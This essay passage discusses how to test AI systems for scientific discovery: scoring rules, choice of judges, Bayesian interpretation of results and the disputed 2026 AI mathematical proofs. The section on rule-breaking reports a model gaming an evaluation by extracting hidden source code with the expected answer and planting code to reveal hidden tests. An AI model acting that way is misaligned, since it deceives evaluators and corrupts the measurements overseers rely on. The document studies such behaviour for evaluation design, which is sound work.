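One of their side experiments shows how many misses a count of hits can leave out. When gpt-oss-20b received only the list of elements, its 16 tries per material produced an average of 13.67 different formulas, and the right one was among them for 13.9 percent of the materials. That works out to about 98 different formulas for every hit (13.67/0.139), and a chemist without the recorded answer would have had to investigate them all. Some of the misses may be real materials that meet the request, because the experiment counts only the recorded formula as correct.

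A scoring rule can take this into account. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and no answer earns nothing. If a share γ of a system's guesses are true, it gains γ − c(1 − γ) points per guess on average, so guessing raises its score only if γ is above c/(1 + c). If c is 1, the system has to be right more than half the time. The penalty should reflect how much work it takes to expose a false answer. It can be close to zero when a computer checks proofs, but it should be substantial when physicists have to spend weeks on each theory. It shouldn't be so high that one false conjecture cancels a great discovery. Einstein, for example, published wrong equations for gravity before the right ones.

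If a system tests its own guesses and announces only those that pass, the ratio γ can be much higher for its announcements than for its initial guesses. The tester should score what the system submits as its answer and keep the discarded guesses in the record.

### When a system breaks the rules

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how one scoring rule can decide a result. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

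| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

If the pass mark had been 40 hours, an ordinary working week, the model would have failed under METR's standard rule and passed under the other two.

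Counting the cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. It also inflates the score of a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck, because it removes runs that would have been failures. The standard rule is the best of the three for a test of unaided reasoning, since a model that copies a hidden answer hasn't reasoned its way to it. The rule may be too harsh on a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly, but a tester can reduce the harshness by closing the loophole and repeating the task, if the rules provide for this in advance.

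METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It suspects that the wording of its prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so a pass mark of 40 hours would rest on a handful of tasks, whatever the rule on cheating.

### Who should judge

Somebody also has to decide whether a run involved cheating and whether an answer is right. The table compares four possible judges.

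| Judge | Expertise | Interest in the verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | knows the system best | gains from a pass | may announce a success before outsiders have checked it |
| Contractual panel | depends on its members | the companies that appoint it gain or lose money | may have no public members or criteria |
| Independent institute | can recruit specialists for each field | may need the developer's access or donations | confidentiality agreements can limit what it publishes |
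| AI model | broad but uneven | may come from the same company as the candidate | favours certain positions, longer answers and its own output |

Two results from July 2025 show why an outside judge matters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), former medalists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google DeepMind's score was officially certified. The medalists may have been just as strict, but only the official graders mark everyone to the same standard.

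A developer can also misjudge its system's work in good faith. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recounts that OpenAI thought one of its proofs for an earlier round of First Proof was probably correct, but reassessed it after criticism from experts and other readers.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the two companies were to appoint the panel in their contract themselves. Their opposing interests might have kept the panel honest in a dispute between them, but no member would have had the job of protecting the public from a verdict that suited both companies.

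Independent institutes have no such contract to settle, but they often depend on developers for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. On the other hand, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a version without its usual safeguards, which few outsiders see.

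First Proof is a good model for limiting the influence of money. It accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one of the four systems in its second batch was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The organizers ran every system themselves, recruited 30 specialists as referees, and assigned two or three to each solution. They gave each set of solutions a random animal name so the referees didn't know which system had written it. The mathematicians who supplied the problems had to promise not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. This process graded 39 solutions, and the organizers would have to repeat it for every new system.

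An AI judge costs far less, but its errors are systematic. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews studies in which AI judges favoured answers because of their order, length or tone, and preferred their own output to other models'. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that can also read images and found that padding an answer without changing its meaning swayed them more than reversing the order. Self-preference is harder to measure because a model's own answer may really be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. Testers can reduce these problems by swapping the order of answers, limiting their length and using a judge from a different company.

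For an Einstein test, the greater danger is that the judge requires an answer to match the historical one too closely. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge marked some correct proofs as incomplete because they left out a case covered in the longer human proof. The problem didn't require that case, and two human experts overturned the verdicts. A judge that uses Einstein's papers as its answer key could likewise reject an equivalent theory of gravity. The judge's ratings also shouldn't reach the candidate, although they did in Machina Mirabilis.

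Mathematics has a fifth kind of judge, a program that checks formal proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom use one called Comparator, which accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the stated conjecture and uses only Lean's standard axioms. Neither a stake in the result nor the length of the proof can bias its verdict. But a person still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem, and a system may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it.

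### When the judges disagree

Two careful judges could agree about every line of a proof and still grade it differently because they apply different standards. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two grading policies for mathematical proofs. The first follows the standard of a rigorous olympiad solution and treats leaving out a difficult argument that the result needs as a "substantial" fault. The second, written for research mathematics, treats the same omission as "minor" if the solution states the missing claim and gives a plausible route to it.

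First Proof's referees graded each solution as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject, and the first two grades counted as a pass. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives some idea of how often the referees were unanimous. To build a test for automatic graders, it excluded one error-prone system and kept only solutions that every referee had rated flawless or every referee had said needed major revisions. Only 16 of about 30 solutions remained, 13 of them flawed. The others weren't all disputed, since this filter also drops any solution that every referee thought needed minor revisions.

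The rule for combining verdicts also matters. Suppose each of three referees judges independently and is wrong 10 percent of the time. A flawed answer then passes 27 percent of the time if one favourable verdict is enough, about 3 percent under majority rule, and 0.1 percent if all three must approve. But requiring unanimity would also reject 27 percent of correct answers. Majority rule makes sense for a test with many tasks, where a few mistakes hardly change the total. For a single major claim, such as a new theory of gravity, the tester might require unanimity but let the system's developers reply to objections.

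Whatever the pass rule, the report should include each judge's verdict, so that readers who would set a stricter standard can recount the passes. First Proof published its referee reports, and a chart reproduced by the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences shows every reviewer's grade for each problem and system. The chart also separates minor revisions for mathematical errors from those for poor citations.

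A report on an AGI test should also describe each disagreement between judges. If one judge claims to have found an error, the others can check that line and usually settle the matter. If the judges agree on what the system did but not on whether it is enough, the criterion was unclear. The tester should then publish the result under both readings and clarify the criterion before the next run. Changing it for the current run would let the judges choose the pass mark after seeing the system's answer.

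## What a pass or a failure would show

A system with no ability to make discoveries can pass a held-out discovery test through a leak or a lucky guess, and a capable system can fail. How much a pass or a failure should change people's view of the system depends on how often these errors happen.

### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a pass or a failure should change an estimate of a system's ability. Suppose a physicist thinks before the test that a system has a 20 percent chance of being able to make discoveries of this size by unaided reasoning. She thinks a system with that ability would pass 50 percent of the time, since even Einstein took years and made mistakes, and a system without it would pass 10 percent of the time.

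Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would have the ability, and 100 of those would pass. Of the other 800, 80 would pass. Her belief after a pass should therefore be

100/(100 + 80) = 56 percent.

That is little better than a coin toss. If the testers cut false passes to 1 percent, only 8 of the 800 would pass, and her belief after a pass would rise to 100/108, or 93 percent.

A failure changes her belief less than a pass does. In the first case, 100 able systems and 720 unable ones fail, so her belief drops from 20 percent to 100/820, or about 12 percent. The table adds two cases in which an able system is more likely to pass.

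| Able systems that pass | Unable systems that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| 50% | 1% | 93% | 11% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 90% | 1% | 96% | 2% |

How much a pass shows depends on the ratio of the two pass rates. Improving the test can at most double the 50 percent rate, but better control of leaks can cut the 10 percent rate to 1 percent or less. A tester who wants a pass to be convincing should therefore spend the money on dating the texts, searching the data and recording the run. These precautions add almost nothing to what a failure shows. To make a failure informative, the tester has to give an able system a fair chance, with enough time, enough text and a question it can understand.

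The false-pass rate is hard to measure. A tester could run the test on systems that almost certainly lack the ability, such as much smaller models trained on the same texts, and count how many pass. But showing that the rate is below 1 percent again takes about 300 runs, this time with no passes. Small models also retain less of their training texts, so they may not recall leaked material that a bigger model would.

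### Whether the system reasoned its way to the answer

People may draw three conclusions from a pass: that the system reasoned its way to this answer, that it has a general capacity for discovery, and that it is AGI. According to an old argument, behaviour can't establish even the weakest of these.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour and store them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would do as well as a person in Turing's test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

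Nobody could build this machine. If a judge had only ten sensible things to say at each of 100 turns, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ branches, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew this, but an imaginary machine was enough for his argument about what intelligence means. A tester only has to worry about machines that can exist, and the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that a long enough Turing test rules out look-up tables because they would be too large. *Against LLM reductionism* disputes the similar charge that today's models are "just" massive look-up tables, citing evidence that they can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world.

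A lookup table could pass an Einstein test with a single entry, a statement of general relativity that would fit on a few pages. The argument that such a table would be too large applies to conversation, which can branch in countless ways, but not to this test.

However, Block's programmers could write the machine's entries only because they knew what a sensible reply looked like, and nobody in 1911 knew the field equations. If the cutoff held, the system had no finished answer to look up, and all that remains of Block's objection is the worry that later material leaked into the training data. A discovery test excludes a remembered answer more directly than any other test, and this is its greatest strength.

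The judges can also question the system after the run. They might ask which of its predictions would change if it gave up one assumption, or have it apply the theory to a case it hasn't considered. A stored answer to the original question wouldn't answer these, and each further question multiplies the number of entries that a table of stored answers would need.

### Zahavy's missing step

Suppose the judges are satisfied that the system reasoned. The pass could still be a fluke, and how seriously to take that possibility depends on whether a system of this kind could have a general capacity for discovery at all. Zahavy argued in January 2026 that language models can't. He relies on a distinction made by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce between three kinds of inference:

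- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case and works out the result.
- **Induction** collects many cases and results and finds the rule behind them.
- **Abduction** starts from a surprising result and comes up with a new rule or circumstance that would explain it.

In his view, language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

Zahavy uses general relativity as his example because he thinks induction and deduction could not have produced its starting point, the equivalence principle. Einstein had hardly any data that the old theory got wrong, which induction would have required, and the principle was itself a premise for deduction. Zahavy thinks Einstein found it by imagining the bodily sensations of somebody in an accelerating lift. A model that handles only text has no sensations to draw on, so Zahavy proposes giving AI systems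 a world model, a simulated environment in which they can act and see what happens.

If Zahavy is right, no model trained only on text will pass an open-ended Einstein test. But his paper reports no experiment, and he infers a general limit from one discovery. We know about Einstein's thinking during that discovery mainly from his own recollections. According to *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), Einstein drew the diagram of the "jump" from experience to axioms, which gave Zahavy his title, in a 1952 letter, some 45 years after the discovery.

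*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, by Michael Shalyt and colleagues, reviews AI's record in physics and sorts discoveries into new solutions, new equations, and new frameworks or principles. AI systems have contributed to the first two groups, for example by predicting how proteins fold and finding a formula for how dark matter concentrates. As of July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues had found no AI discovery in the third group, where they place general relativity.

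They blame the difficulty of judging which strange idea is worth years of work, rather than a lack of creativity, because a large enough search will always turn up new ideas. Good physicists make this judgment partly by a feeling that they rarely write down, so a model has little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus of a field, and a revolutionary idea looks wrong by that standard. Unlike Zahavy's, this diagnosis allows that a language model could improve with different training.

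### Replies to Zahavy

Most of the replies dispute the idea that discovery needs a body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a constant. Classical physics did not include such packets, and no bodily experience suggests them. Planck arrived at them mathematically, using a method of counting arrangements that he had previously distrusted.

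Planck's example works as an argument against the need for a body, but less well as an example of a discovery made without data. Balani and Panda say Planck was responding to the absurd theoretical prediction that a hot object gives off infinite energy. But he also had new, precise measurements of the light from hot objects, and Shalyt and colleagues class his early radiation formula with Kepler's laws, as a fit to data that still lacked an underlying principle. So Planck may have had the error signal that Zahavy says Einstein lacked. Balani and Panda also don't think language models can jump, but they blame the fact that a model with fixed weights faces no physical consequences for holding on to a wrong theory.

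They also summarize two other replies. In one, Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later found another route to general relativity. He started from special relativity and quantum field theory, supposed that a massless particle of a certain type carries gravity, and deduced the same field equations. The theory can therefore be reached without the thought experiment about a lift. Feynman's route doesn't help a system with a 1911 cutoff, however, because quantum field theory came later. In the other, Farmer argues that some abductions consist of noticing that two separately developed ideas are the same. Einstein's may have been one, since he recognized that resistance to acceleration and response to gravity were a single quantity. A model trained on a wide range of texts might be rather good at finding such matches.

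Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tried to measure part of the jump. In their smallest puzzle, a model has to fill in a hidden set that lies between two known elements. The obvious answer is a single element. The researchers then require the set to have at most three elements and an operation that moves something, undoes itself when repeated, and does not move the element reached from the first known one. The only structure that fits has one element that stays put and two that swap places.

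Without the requirements, models from three leading companies (GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials. When given the requirements, they found the right structure in 159 of 162, so they can abandon the obvious answer. But the researchers told the models what the answer had to satisfy and what form it should take, and they acknowledge that Einstein's leap also involved proposing both. Zahavy could accept all of the results and still call the task deduction.

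The experiment also shows that a system can fail a test because its answers were cut short. Four open models solved only 177 of 432 puzzles when the researchers limited each answer to 12,000 tokens, and 250 of the answers hit that limit before they were finished. With a limit of 18,000 tokens, the models solved 353. A tester who had used only the lower limit would have blamed a lack of ability for failures that were mostly caused by the limit.

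### The mathematical results of 2026

Solutions by AI systems to several famous mathematical problems were announced in the second half of 2026. Whether they refute Zahavy, as they appear to, depends on how far anyone has checked them and what kind of achievement they are.

In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in a finite time, with a version in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions and found that they don't match. For example, one estimate in OpenAI's paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code supports the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the code doesn't verify it. According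 to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

In a simpler example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong. A judge who wants to know how a system reasoned therefore can't assume that the proof it wrote for people is the one Lean checked.

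The origin of the Navier–Stokes proof is also disputed. The Week's *Proof* reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge accuse OpenAI of taking from their unpublished work, for which they had used an OpenAI model. OpenAI denies it. Whoever is right, a partial solution to an unsolved problem can leak, because it can be in someone's chat history for months before anyone publishes it.

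The next big claim came on 26 October, when OpenAI said a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, in the sense of being mathematically sound. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize problem. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the stated problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which they had not released.

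The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, found Balaban's programme very complex but saw no obvious obstacle in it. He believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the model did an enormous amount of hard work using an approach that someone had already found.

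Checking of the other results is at different stages:

- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis**, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI published a disproof and a Lean version in October, and independent examination was still under way when Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, reviewed the claim the next day.
- **A special case of the Hodge conjecture**, among the results OpenAI released on 6 October. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says it has made his own work easier, but he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article.
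- **The Riemann hypothesis**, about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge, now at Anthropic, announced in November that he had a proof made with the company's Claude model. 72news.ru repeats a newspaper report that researchers have verified it, but doesn't name them, so this one needs better confirmation.

Even if every proof is correct, the results would not refute the narrow form of Zahavy's argument. People had stated each problem and fixed the axioms before the system began, and Zahavy counts deriving theorems from given premises as deduction. He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences. Vishnu Jejjala, a theoretical physicist at Wits University, makes the same distinction in HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. He says the result shows that language models can carry out long and difficult arguments towards a fixed target, but that choosing the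 right physical principles is a different task.

Counterexamples are harder to dismiss as mere deduction, because the system has to invent an object that nobody has described. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics. Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that was opaque until mathematicians worked out a geometric explanation. Both inventions still satisfy axioms that people supplied. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that none of Peirce's three kinds of reasoning (induction, deduction and abduction) explains on its own where new mathematics comes from, which makes it risky to infer from his list what a model can't do.

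The mathematical results are therefore best treated as a reason to start with a higher belief. If the physicist starts at 40 percent instead of 20 because of them, a pass raises her belief to 77 percent with the leakier test and 97 percent with the cleaner one. The results can't replace the test, because none of them shows a system choosing new principles for physics.

### From one discovery to many

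Testing a system on more discoveries would better support a claim that it can make discoveries in general. Suppose it has to make at least three of five. An able system that succeeds half the time on each would pass 50 percent of the time, as before. A system that lacks the ability and has a 10 percent chance on each would pass only 0.9 percent of the time. A pass would then raise the probability that the system is able from 20 percent to 94 percent, as much as a single test with very few false passes would.

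This works only if the false passes are independent, which is usually true of lucky guesses but often not of leaks. If a library has misdated its scientific journals, the same mistake can put all five answers into the training data. The committee should therefore choose discoveries from different fields and periods, and have separate teams compile the texts.

In a January 2025 version of the protocol, written before two more authors joined them, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld suggest a second phase for systems that succeed on past discoveries. These systems would train on all current knowledge and work on unsolved problems, starting with mathematics and physics, where people can verify the answers, and then moving on to political and biomedical problems. This is a much better test of a general capacity than another historical case.

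A failure in the second phase would be hard to interpret. As Shalyt and colleagues point out, a system might rediscover past theories and invent simple theories for artificial worlds, but produce nothing comparable about the real one. The reason could be that the undiscovered laws of physics are too complicated or beyond the reach of experiment, rather than a flaw in the system.

### From discovery to general intelligence

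Hassabis has said that a system that passed the Einstein test would be AGI. Failing it wouldn't show that a system isn't AGI, since nearly everyone would fail, including almost all the physicists of 1911. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld proposed it as a test for superintelligence. They say that a pass would "strongly indicate the possibility" of superintelligence and that a failure doesn't rule it out.

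A system might fail with the limited records of the past and still make discoveries with today's data. The opposing argument is that people become intelligent after reading very little, so a good design should manage with old texts too. That may be true of some future design. But today's language models need more text than the past can supply, so their failure would be weak evidence of what the same design could do with modern data.

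A pass might not be enough to show that a system has general intelligence. One discovery shows great depth in one field, and a system that derived general relativity might still be unable to run a small shop for a month. A test based on documents also wouldn't assess hearing, and it would reveal very little about how the system gets on with people.

On the other hand, developing a new theory requires many abilities at once. The system has to pick a problem, read widely, keep several conflicting demands in mind, learn unfamiliar mathematics and find its own mistakes. In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann had an expression very close to the one in the final equations, but dropped it because they wrongly believed it didn't agree with Newton's law for weak gravity. A system that could find such an error without help would be doing something quite unlike what a chess engine does.

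We would be confident that a person who did all this could learn most other jobs, because experience shows that people's abilities tend to go together. The abilities of AI systems are much more uneven, and nobody yet knows how well a talent for theoretical physics predicts their other abilities. Until someone has measured this, a tester should check those abilities directly.

Some rough numbers show what this means for a claim of AGI. Suppose a clean pass leaves the physicist 93 percent sure that the system can make a discovery of this kind. She thinks that such a system has a 60 percent chance of making discoveries in other fields too, and that one which can do so has a 50 percent chance of meeting her criterion for AGI. Her belief that the system has both the wider capacity for discovery and AGI is then

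0.93 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 28 percent.

Cutting the rate of false passes tenfold again, to 0.1 percent, would bring this only to 30 percent. Testing the system on discoveries in other fields, and then on a broad range of ordinary tasks, could move the figure much further in either direction. Funding should go to those tests once the leaks are under control.
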